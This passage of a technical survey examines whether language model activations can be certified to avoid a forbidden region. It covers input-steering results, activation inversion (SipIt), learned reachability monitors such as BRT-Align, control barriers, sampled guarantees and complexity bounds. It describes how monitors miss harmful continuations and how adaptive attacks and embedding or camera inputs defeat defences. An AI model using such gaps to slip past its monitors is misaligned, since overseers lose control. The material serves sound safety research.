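The inputs can be found in practice. Jiang and Haghtalab tested 20 sentences from newspaper articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2 was trained, and 25 sequences of random words. Gradient descent found input vectors that made GPT-2 output all 45 texts, taking about ten seconds per token.

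### What changes when outputs become inputs

Jiang and Haghtalab also prove a negative result about generation. Let b₁ be the model's output vector for a prompt, and b₂ its output after b₁ has been appended to the input. In each block, the output at a position differs from the input at that position by a bounded amount. Over the whole model, the difference is at most some constant *C*, whatever the prompt and its length. The input at the last position of the second step is b₁ itself, so

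‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C

Pairs of outputs that are farther apart than *C* are impossible, and the two-step map is never surjective.

The theorem gives limited protection because it rules out certain pairs but no single vector. A forbidden region usually applies to one hidden state at a time, and b₂ alone can still take any value. This is because b₂ depends continuously on the prompt's last vector and differs from it by at most 2C, so the fixed-point argument applies again. The same holds at any later step, with a larger constant. If inputs are unrestricted, a continuous prompt can therefore steer the model into the region at any chosen step.

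The bound behind the theorem gives a simple certificate when the inputs are limited. If every input embedding has norm at most *E*, every hidden state has norm at most *E* + *C* for texts of any length, so the model can't reach a region outside the ball of that radius. Like the invariant from layer normalisation, though, this bound can't exclude a region drawn around the activations of real harmful texts.

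Jiang and Haghtalab stress that their theorems assume direct control over the embeddings. A chatbot's user can only choose tokens, but a robot's camera gives an attacker something close to direct control. For one common design of robot controller, they prove that almost any sequence of actions has a sequence of observations that causes it.

### Text fills almost none of the space

A model with a finite context window can take only finitely many texts as input, so it has finitely many reachable activations. Even without a length limit, the texts are countable. Either way, the reachable activations have zero volume. A forbidden region can therefore have a large preimage among continuous inputs and still contain no activation that any text produces.

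This also limits what we can conclude from volumes. For example, PREMAP can certify that at least 90% of a set of inputs, by volume, lead to the desired output, but every text in the set could belong to the remaining 10%.

Even if inputs are restricted to text, the preimage may not be empty. If the forbidden region encloses activations of known harmful texts, recorded in the same model at the same layer, those texts are in the preimage by construction. A claim that no prompt reaches the region is then false, and so is a claim that no continuation of an empty prompt reaches it under plain sampling. A true certificate has to exclude those texts by limiting the prompts or the decoding rule, and then show that no permitted text is in the preimage.

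For one flat boundary, the last step is easy. Suppose the verifier has proved that every sequence of embeddings e₁, …, e_n leading into the region satisfies

c₁·e₁ + c₂·e₂ + … + c_n·e_n ≥ d

Each term depends on one token, so the verifier can pick the token with the largest value at every position. If the total is still below *d*, no text of this length reaches the region. For 1,024 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes about 51 million dot products, which is little work for a modern processor. It is harder to obtain a boundary tight enough to exclude anything, because the bounds used to derive it must hold over a domain that contains the entire vocabulary. If several loose boundaries exclude the texts only in combination, the verifier can no longer choose each token independently, and finding an input that satisfies all the conditions can be hard.

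### Recovering the text behind an activation

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that activations can in principle be translated back into text, which may seem to make bounds unnecessary. The theorem covers GPT-type models with smooth activation functions such as GELU, a finite vocabulary and a finite context window. If the initial parameters are random and training takes finitely many steps of gradient descent, then with probability one the model is injective, meaning that no two prompts have the same final hidden state at their last token.

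The proof uses the squared distance between the hidden states of two prompts, as a function of the model's parameters. This function is analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. This one isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random initial parameters therefore avoid the set where the distance is zero, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent does not map a region of positive volume into that set.

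This does not conflict with surjectivity. Continuous inputs can produce every activation, while texts produce a sparse collection of activations that are all different.

The theorem concerns exact real numbers. In bfloat16, GPT-2-small's hidden state of 768 numbers can take at most about 10³⁶⁹⁹ values, while there are around 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible contexts, so some contexts must share a hidden state. Such collisions seem to be extremely rare among ordinary texts. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts in several models, about five billion pairs in each, and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma-3-1B, and again found none.

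The SipIt algorithm recovers a text from its hidden states at one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token fixed and repeats the search for each later position in turn. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, it needs at most T|V| trials, or about a million for 20 tokens in GPT-2. SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

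SipIt is fast because it knows the hidden state at every position and can recover one token at a time. A forbidden region does not provide this sequence of states. It may restrict only the last hidden state and leave the earlier ones free. A verifier searching for a text that ends in the region could not reject a wrong first token early, and might have to check up to |V|ᵀ texts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a text efficiently from its last state alone, even when that state is known exactly.

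Testing points from the region one by one doesn't work either. Showing that no text produces a particular point doesn't rule out its neighbours, and the region has infinitely many points. A sequence of numbers illustrates the difference between inverting a point and deciding a region. Suppose we multiply √2 by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keep only the digits after the decimal point. No value ever repeats, so each one identifies its multiplier. But we can't tell from this alone whether any of the first ten values lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Calculating them in turn gives 0.414, 0.828, 0.243, 0.657, 0.071, 0.485, 0.899 and 0.314, so the eighth value is in that range.

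Karnik and Bansal reduce the state to the latest token's hidden state. Injectivity means that, in exact arithmetic, this hidden state almost always identifies the whole text, and therefore everything the model can write next. Reachability analysis can't use this because it works with sets, and even a small set around one hidden state may contain the states of other texts with different continuations. Karnik and Bansal train a network to estimate which hidden states lead to harm, rather than propagating sets.

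## Do learned or sampled reachable sets count as certificates?

Karnik and Bansal's network approximates a value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that assigns each state a number instead of enclosing the reachable states in a shape. Such a network can handle states with thousands of coordinates. But it can overestimate or underestimate the value, so it doesn't certify that a model never enters a forbidden region. Tests on random samples can add a statistical guarantee, but only for inputs drawn the same way.

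### The worst future margin

The method starts from a margin function ℓ, which is positive outside the forbidden region and zero or negative inside it. A common choice is the distance to the region's edge, with a minus sign for points inside. If a system has only one possible future, the value of a state is the smallest margin on its path up to the horizon *T*. A positive value means that the path never enters the region, and all other states belong to the backward reachable tube. The computation runs from the last step to the first, with f(x) as the next state:

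V_T(x) = ℓ(x)

V_t(x) = min(ℓ(x), V_{t+1}(f(x)))

In the earlier example with two tokens, the next state is half the old one plus 1 or −1, and the forbidden region runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The margin is therefore |x − 0.5| − 0.2. Greedy decoding takes the state from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, with margins of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The value over two steps is the smallest of these, 0.3, so the run is safe.

When several next states are possible, the recursion in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) takes the highest value among them, because the robots it studies choose their own actions. A certificate for sampled text has to take the lowest, because any permitted token may come next. Under sampling, state 0 can go to −1 and then to 0.5, where the margin is −0.2, so state 0 has a value of −0.2 even though a controller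 could have kept it safe.

The standard way to solve the recursion is to store a value at every point of a grid, which limits such methods to about five dimensions. With 100 points per axis, a five-dimensional grid has 10 billion points. A hidden state of Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model that Karnik and Bansal studied, has 1,536 dimensions, so even two points per axis would give about 10⁴⁶² points.

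A neural network can learn the value function without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, and a car-racing demonstration with more than 16,000 input numbers. Size therefore no longer prevents researchers from getting an answer, but the network may rate a dangerous state as safe because its error "carries no preferred sign" (Jang and Xiao, 2026, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*).

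### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal call their method BRT-Align, after the backward reachable tube. They use the latest token's hidden state at layer 20 as the state and assume greedy decoding. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is 0.5 minus that probability.

The value function is a small network with two hidden layers. Karnik and Bansal train it on about 300,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection that covers 14 categories of harm, together with each language model's own completions. In one version, every hidden state in a completion gets the margin of the finished text as its target. The other version uses the recursion with a discount γ of 0.99, which makes training more stable:

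V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}))

The recursive version approximates a tube, so it should also catch text that is offensive in the middle but not at the end. The tests don't measure this advantage because they use only each completion's final score.

Karnik and Bansal compared BRT-Align with two other methods. The first is the safety polytope from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. Its training pushes safe examples inside every flat boundary and each unsafe example outside at least one. When an activation falls outside the polytope, the method searches for the nearest activation inside it, using a few optimisation steps per token. The second, RE-Control (2024), learns to predict how safe the finished text will be and adjusts activations to raise that prediction.

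These are the detection results for Llama2-7B:

| Monitor | Offensive completions flagged | Inoffensive completions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety polytope | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, final label | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| BRT-Align, recursive | 98.5% | 75.0% |

The polytope flagged almost everything and RE-Control almost nothing. The set-up may partly explain these extreme results, since the polytope classified 84% to 91% of test examples correctly in its own study.

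The recursive version raised its first correct alarm after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model, and the final-label version after 10 to 29. Karnik and Bansal conclude that the recursive version anticipates harmful completions by 7 to 10 tokens. But their published averages give the alarm's position in the text, not its distance from the first offensive word.

BRT-Align can also steer the model. When the predicted value falls to a threshold, the method tries random changes to the hidden state within a set radius and applies the one with the highest predicted value. Of the prompts that led to offensive text without steering, the next table gives the share that led to inoffensive text with steering.

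| Model | Safety polytope | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final label | BRT-Align, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

The recursive version did best on every model and was faster than both other methods, but 15% to 46% of these prompts still led to offensive text. The comparison also favours BRT-Align somewhat. Karnik and Bansal tuned the steering settings of BRT-Align and RE-Control on the BeaverTails test set but left the polytope method at its defaults. The same classifier also scored the results and supplied the training targets.

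Steering made some answers less coherent. One steered completion included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The changes to the hidden state can also be large. For Qwen2-1.5B, the search radius was 100 and the longest layer-20 activation had a length of 80, so the search could replace an activation entirely.

### Where the guarantee is lost

BRT-Align discards the cache, so it can't reliably distinguish texts that have nearly the same hidden state but continue differently. Suppose two such texts have worst future margins of 0.4 and −0.2. A sound value function must return at most −0.2 for both. A network trained to minimise squared error would return their average, 0.1, and the second text would pass as safe.

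*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) acknowledges the same problem for AI agents. When one internal state can represent several states of the world, a sound analysis must require that none of them is a failure. To keep the exposition simple, the paper treats each internal state as a single estimate of the world.

The discount causes another error, even if the network fits the recursion perfectly. If the text has the highest possible margin, 0.5, until it becomes offensive *k* tokens later with a margin of −0.5, the recursion gives

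V = 0.5 − 0.99ᵏ

This is positive once *k* reaches 69, so the monitor passes a text that is certain to become offensive. If the final margin is only −0.1, 19 tokens are enough.

The network's fitting errors come on top of this. A sound estimate *W* must never exceed the true value, and it is enough that every state *x* satisfies

W(x) ≤ min(ℓ(x), W(f(x)))

The states with positive *W* then form an invariant outside the forbidden region. Jang and Xiao train networks towards such an estimate for robots among obstacles, and search for states that violate the inequality. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) describes another correction, which raises the safety threshold to the highest value the network gives any unsafe state. Both approaches need a guarantee over all states. Proving one for a language model would require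 bounds on the whole transformer, which the learned value function was supposed to make unnecessary.

The failure set is also uncertain because it depends on a classifier. The classifier takes text as input, so it doesn't define a region of activations, and two texts with nearly the same hidden state can get different margins. It covers only offensive language, so a polite answer with dangerous instructions could have a high margin throughout. Karnik and Bansal leave misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and jailbreaks to future work.

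An experiment by Pandya and colleagues shows that an exact definition of failure doesn't solve the other problems. A language model steered a simulated car using text descriptions of the road, and the margin was the car's true distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Their learned monitor rated as safe 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but also 44% of the actions from which recovery failed.

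Karnik and Bansal argue for BRT-Align as a monitor. Training a model on human preferences offers no protection while the model is running, and many existing safeguards react only after harmful text has appeared. A monitor that looks ahead can stop the model or call in a person, while leaving most harmless text alone. It can be useful even if it makes some errors. On BeaverTails, 14% of Llama2-7B's completions were offensive. If the detection rates above applied to 10,000 such prompts, the recursive monitor would miss about 21 of 1,409 offensive completions and raise 2,146 false alarms. That could be acceptable if a false alarm only triggers a second check.

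### Control barriers

A control barrier is a function *h* that is positive or zero on the safe set, together with a rule that limits how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0

As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so a state that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The controller has to find an input that satisfies this condition at every moment.

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, apply the idea to a single pass through a transformer, treating depth in the network as time. A classifier scores the toxicity of the text that the last token's vector would produce, and *h* is a threshold minus this score. The controller can move the first token's vector freely at every depth. This affects the last token only through attention, so it changes that token's velocity and not its position directly. The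 proof therefore uses a second-order barrier, which also limits how fast the score may approach the threshold.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. Silvestre and colleagues replace the network's separate layers with a continuous flow and do not bound the resulting error for a real model. The toxicity score must be smooth, and its gradient must not vanish outside the interior of the safe set. The pass for each token must start inside the safe set. The researchers leave the design of the controller to others and report no experiments.

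The proof also requires that the controller can change the last token's velocity in every direction. Silvestre and colleagues show that, for any given state, almost every choice of attention weights allows this. But a model has one set of weights, and their result doesn't guarantee that the same set works at every state, as the proof requires.

Suppose that the token vectors lie on a circle, all attention weights are equal, and the values equal the token vectors. If the first and last tokens have angles θ₁ and θ_k, the first token contributes an amount proportional to sin(θ₁ − θ_k) to the last token's velocity. When the two tokens are at a right angle, this contribution is at its maximum and a small movement of the first token doesn't change it, so the condition fails. Small changes to the model's weights shift this point but don't remove it. A single token also has limited influence, which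 the other tokens together may outweigh.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains barriers on hidden states from safe and unsafe answers, then corrects the hidden state at each token with a direct formula. Its theorem assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the correction prescribes over one short step. At the default strength, α = 0.01, the theorem requires the correction to remove only 1% of a violation per token, so halving a violation could take 69 tokens even if the assumption held.

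The method did better in tests than this weak guarantee would suggest. The average attack success rate over nine standard attacks fell to 1.3% or less on each of four models. For an attack designed to adapt to defences, the rate ranged from 1.6% on Llama2-7B to 53% on Gemma-2-9B. Raising α to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but it also raised the model's refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers being correct and do not cover the worst case for generated text.

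### Sampling the reachable outputs

*GenCtrl* estimates reachable sets from a model's outputs alone. An experimenter fixes a starting prompt, draws further inputs at random and sorts the outputs into *N* bins, such as safe and unsafe. With confidence 1 − δ, the samples include every bin that has a probability of at least *p*, provided that their number *m* satisfies

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

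For two bins, *p* = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this takes 3,688 samples. If none is unsafe, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in a thousand is unsafe. The theorem does not cover outputs rarer than *p*, so *GenCtrl* overstates the result when it describes outputs missing from the estimate as unreachable with the stated confidence.

The result requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it applies only to the chosen starting prompts, distribution of inputs and way of grouping outputs. In one test, three small models had up to five turns to produce text at every requested level of formality. None did so when the first request contained no examples, but two did when it contained five. An output that seems unreachable with one kind of prompt may therefore be easy to reach with another.

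Attackers also don't choose their inputs at random. If the inputs are random strings of ten GPT-2 tokens, a single harmful string has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, and by the formula, a tester would need more than 10⁴⁷ samples to be confident of finding it. An attacker who searches with the model's gradients may need far fewer attempts.

The same kind of statistics can test a learned safe set. Lin and Bansal draw *N* states from the set, simulate each one and count the number *k* that turn out to be unsafe. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of the set is at most ε if

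Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* states from *N*. In a problem with three cars and nine dimensions, tolerating some unsafe samples lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974%, but increased the volume of the verified set from 0.56 to 0.81. Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction, a popular method for putting error bounds on a model's predictions, reduces to this kind of test.

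BRT-Align could get this kind of guarantee. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the recursive monitor would pass 6,466 completions, of which 21 would be offensive. The formula then limits the offensive share of passed completions to about 0.6%, with 99.9% confidence. This guarantee would hold for prompts drawn the same way as those in BeaverTails and for the tweet classifier's definition of offensive.

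### Correcting a filter while it runs

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The successive states of one run violate this assumption because each depends on the one before. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust a learned filter as it runs. At every step their method predicts a lower bound on the next safety value, checks it one step later and becomes more cautious after an error. The update is

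α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − e_t)

where α is the target error rate, α_t is the rate currently used to set the bound, λ is the learning rate, and e_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. After *T* steps, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ)

If the target and starting rates are both 5% and λ = 0.1, the error rate could still be as high as 15.5% after 100 steps.

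Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits errors relative to the learned value function, whose estimate of the danger may be wrong, and it doesn't certify the backup policy that takes over when the filter intervenes. They tested the method on simulated vehicles, not on language models. Limiting the average error rate also doesn't ensure that a model never enters a forbidden region, because a single entry in 100 tokens is a rate of only 1% but still violates the certificate.

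## How hard is the problem in principle?

Set propagation gives sound bounds that are often too loose to use, while learned and sampled methods give useful answers without a certificate. Better algorithms might give sound bounds that are tight enough to use, unless the problem is too hard for any algorithm. Complexity theory addresses that possibility by analyzing how much time or memory a problem requires as its instances grow.

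In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), a transformer accepts a text if a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's final vector is positive. If the forbidden region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, the transformer can be set up to accept exactly the texts whose last activation lies in that region. A certificate for all prompts of any length then has to show that the transformer accepts no text at all.

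### The classes and the results

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, or time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory. NEXPTIME is like NP, but with exponentially long solutions and exponential time to check them. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. Each class contains the ones before it.

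A problem is hard for a class if one can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP and PSPACE are both larger than P, but nobody has proved either. NEXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Undecidable problems lie outside all these classes.

The problem's difficulty for language models depends mainly on how precisely the model computes and how long the texts may be. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) covers encoders, which are transformers whose tokens may also attend to later tokens. Bergsträßer and colleagues study attention heads that each read a single token. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) examines rounding inside attention, and *The Computational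 Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) covers state-space models.

| Model | Assumption | Does it accept any text? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Unlimited precision, or bits that grow like log *n* for *n* tokens | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder | At most *n* tokens, with *n* itself counted as the size | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
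| Encoder | At most *n* tokens, with only the digits of *n* counted | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder | Fixed number of bits, repeating position encodings | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Encoder | Fixed number of bits, any position encodings | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer with one-token heads | The latest token wins ties | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
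| Transformer with one-token heads | The earliest token wins ties | In NEXPTIME | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Transformer with two or more layers | Rounding everywhere except inside attention | Undecidable | Yang and colleagues |
| Transformer | Rounding inside attention too | Decidable | Yang and colleagues |
| State-space model | Unlimited precision, or bits that grow like log *n* | Undecidable | Alsmann and Lange |
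| State-space model with an input-dependent rule | Fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and Lange |

The NP-complete and NEXPTIME-complete rows describe the same task with different measures of size. A limit of one million tokens has size one million in the first row and size 20, its number of binary digits, in the second.

A text that takes the model into the forbidden region is a short proof that the model is unsafe, because anyone can run the model on it and check. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP have no short proofs for the answer "no". If they are right, then because this problem is NP-complete, some safe models have no safety proof that is both short and quick to check.

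### Counting without limit

Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability with a tiling puzzle. Each puzzle has a few kinds of square tiles and rules for which kinds may be placed side by side or above one another. The player builds a staircase with any number of rows, placing one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The staircase must begin with one given tile and end with another. No algorithm can determine for every such puzzle whether a solution exists.

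For each puzzle, the proof constructs a four-layer transformer that reads a text as a list of tiles, row by row. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position in the text. In the third layer, attention heads retrieve the next tile in the row and the tile in the same column of the next row, and a feed-forward network checks both against the rules. The last layer combines the results. The transformer accepts exactly the texts that solve the puzzle, so an algorithm that could tell whether such a transformer accepts any text could also tell whether any given puzzle has a solution. The numbers in this computation grow only polynomially with the text's length *n*, so a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough to represent them.

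These heads attend to later tokens, which an autoregressive model can't do, and they don't use softmax. Neither difference seems to make verification easier. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a later proof of undecidability for softmax attention, and Yang and colleagues' proof needs only two layers that count the tokens read so far.

Yang and colleagues translate equations into texts. The number of times a letter occurs stands for the value of a variable, so a text can represent *x* + *y* = *z* by containing as many z's as x's and y's together. Multiplication needs a fixed layout and two helper letters, written here as capitals. For 3 × 2 = 6, the text is

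xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

At every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. These checks force every block to have the same length, so the text contains 3 x's, 2 y's and 6 z's. Yang and colleagues can represent any polynomial equation by joining such texts, and the model accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether such a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable.

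It also follows that no formula can give a length at which testing can safely stop. If we could compute, from the model's size, an upper limit on the length of the shortest accepted text, we could decide the question by trying every text up to that limit.

Real models compute with a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable. A head that spreads its attention evenly over *n* tokens gives each a weight of 1/*n*, which rounds to zero when *n* is large enough, so the head can't keep counting. For encoders with repeating position encodings, Sälzer and colleagues prove that an encoder that accepts at least one text accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, because longer texts contain passages that can be removed without changing the result.

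Some models do need texts that long. Yang and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer with *p* bits of precision that accepts a text only if a certain token occurs at least 2ᵖ times. With *p* = 16, the model rejects every text shorter than 65,536 tokens, so testing only those texts can't show that it accepts anything.

### A counter that takes doubly exponential time

The transformers of Bergsträßer and colleagues can force accepted texts to be far longer. Each head reads only the token with the highest score, and in the main construction the latest token wins ties. The construction begins with a counter of *N* binary digits. For *N* = 4, the text has to look like this:

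0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

At each #, one attention head finds the previous #, and the model checks that the four-digit binary number before the current # is one more than the number before the previous #. Another head checks that each letter is allowed to follow the one before it. The text must begin at 0000 and end at 1111, so it has 16 blocks. With *N* digits it has 2ᴺ blocks, although the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with *N*.

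The numbers can then serve as addresses. The text repeats the whole count many times. Each repetition forms a row of 2ᴺ cells, and the letter in each block is the content of its cell. To find the cell above, a head searches for blocks with the same address. The score is highest where all *N* digits match, and the tie-breaking rule selects the latest match, which is in the previous row. The transformer can therefore check every row against the one before it.

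Now let each row hold a binary number with 2ᴺ digits, one per cell, and require every row to exceed the previous one by 1. Each digit depends only on the digit above and a carry from the neighbouring cell, so the model can check the addition locally. Counting from all zeros to all ones takes 2^(2ᴺ) rows. This is 65,536 rows of 16 cells, or about 6.3 million tokens, for *N* = 4, and about 10³⁰⁸ rows for *N* = 10.

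In the full, more general proof, each row records the memory of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, at one step. With 2ᴺ cells per row, the transformer can check any computation that fits into exponential memory, which makes the problem EXPSPACE-hard. Exponential memory is also enough to solve the problem. Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into a formula of temporal logic, a logic for describing the order of events. The formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer, and checking whether any text satisfies it takes memory polynomial in the formula's length.

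The counter also shows why a verifier can't simply translate the transformer into a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and no other memory. Checking whether an automaton accepts anything is easy. But if it does, it accepts some text no longer than its number of states, so an automaton equivalent to the transformer for *N* = 10 would need more than 10³⁰⁸ states.

### Why the lengths differ

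The doubly exponential texts also occur at fixed precision. This is compatible with the exponential limits found by Sälzer and by Yang and their colleagues because the results assume heads that handle several matching tokens differently. The counter works because a head can select the latest match and so look up the previous row. A head that averages over all matches with rounded weights can detect an earlier match, or count matches up to some limit, but it can't single out the latest.

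Yang and colleagues make this precise by showing that transformers that round inside attention can express exactly what is expressible in a logic whose basic operator for time means "previously". Heads that attend to one token can also express "since", which relates events to the most recent occurrence of something. Consistent with this explanation, Bergsträßer and colleagues find that the problem falls from EXPSPACE-complete to NEXPTIME when ties go to the earliest match instead of the latest.

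GPT-2 matches neither description exactly. It uses softmax attention and rounds its numbers, but it also adds position vectors, which neither construction uses and which might help a head favour recent tokens. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax models with fixed precision can encode such counters.

### State-space models need less memory to check

Alsmann and Lange prove undecidability for state-space models with unlimited precision by simulating a machine with two counters. The machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 or test for zero, and no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will reach its final state. A three-layer state-space model can read a list of the machine's moves, keep both counters in its state, and detect illegal moves.

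With *L* layers, *d* numbers per layer and *b* bits per number, the state can take at most 2^(Ldb) values. On a long enough text the model must return to an earlier state, and the passage in between can be cut without changing the final state. So the shortest accepted text is again at most exponentially long. The verifier can still search for it in polynomial memory, by extending the text one token at a time and storing only the current state and the number of steps.

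This puts the problem in PSPACE, and it is PSPACE-complete with six or more bits for models whose update rule depends on the input. For models with a fixed rule, Alsmann and Lange prove only that it is NP-hard when the number of bits is part of the problem's input. The problem remains impractical even in the smaller class, since one layer with eight 16-bit state variables has 2¹²⁸ possible states, about 3 × 10³⁸.

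### Generation can simulate any computer

These results concern one pass over a given text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what a model gains by generating text and reading it back. A single pass with about log *n* bits can compute no more than a circuit of fixed depth. Transformers with averaging attention can solve exactly the problems in P if they may generate a polynomial number of tokens. With no limit on the number of tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, even with softmax attention and about log *n* bits.

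In such a simulation, the generated text is a log of the machine's steps. Each entry records the machine's internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. To compute the next step, the model adds up all the moves to find the machine's current position. It then finds the latest step at that position and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there.

Deciding safety over an unlimited horizon is therefore at least as hard as the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Suppose the model enters the forbidden region only when the simulated machine stops. An algorithm that could decide, for every model and prompt, whether greedy decoding ever enters the region would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Running the model will eventually reveal a violation if there is one, but otherwise the run may never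 end.

Existing models can take part in such simulations too. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) describes a prompt that makes a Llama 4 model run a universal system, one that can simulate any Turing machine. At each step, the system reads two symbols of a string, appends one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and moves on by one symbol. The model applied all 1,857 rules correctly under greedy decoding. Each step depends on only two symbols, so this finite test covers runs of any length.

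However, the surrounding software has to store the string, which may grow without limit, and show the model a small part of it at a time. The unlimited memory is therefore outside the model. Lewandowski and colleagues also obtained universal systems from untrained networks by learning only a code for the symbols, so this ability does not come from training the network.

### What a finite window changes

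The question is always decidable if the context window is finite. Its difficulty depends on the decoding rule and the horizon *L*. The following table is for a single prompt. The-problem size includes the window and the horizon, both measured in tokens.

| Decoding | Context | Horizon | Can the model enter the region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Any | *L* tokens | In P, because one can run the model |
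| Plain sampling | Any | *L* tokens | In NP, because a bad continuation is quick to check |
| Greedy | Finite window | Unlimited | In PSPACE, because one can run the model and store only the window and a step counter |
| Greedy | Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |

Sampling is harder to certify than greedy decoding over a fixed horizon, but it may be easier over an unlimited horizon with a finite context window. If the software recomputes all activations at every step, a verifier for plain sampling only has to consider single passes over arbitrary text, so the problem stays in NP. A greedy run, however, may visit exponentially many windows before it repeats one.

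### Can anyone verify an agent?

Two papers from November 2026 apply such results to agents, which are language models that can run programs and read their output. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses as its basic example an agent that runs a harmless program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program finishes, which is the halting problem.

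They also show how to defeat any proposed safety test. If the test always gives an answer, they construct an agent that runs the test on its own description and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. If the test certifies only safe agents, they construct a safe agent that it never certifies.

The proofs show that every method either gives a wrong answer about some agent or fails to certify some safe agent, which is a narrower conclusion than the title. An operator can accept the second outcome by deploying only agents that a sound method has certified. Franco and Gershenson note that the basic example no longer works if every program has a time limit.

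They then limit the context, the size of stored values and the running time, which makes safety decidable. Suppose that the window has *L* entries with *B* + 1 possible values each. A verifier that can only observe the agent's response to each context may have to examine

(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

contexts. The proof uses a cyclic sequence in which every possible window occurs exactly once. An agent that follows this sequence visits every full window, and a single dangerous request could occur at any of them. With GPT-2's vocabulary and window, the formula gives about 10⁴⁸¹⁴.

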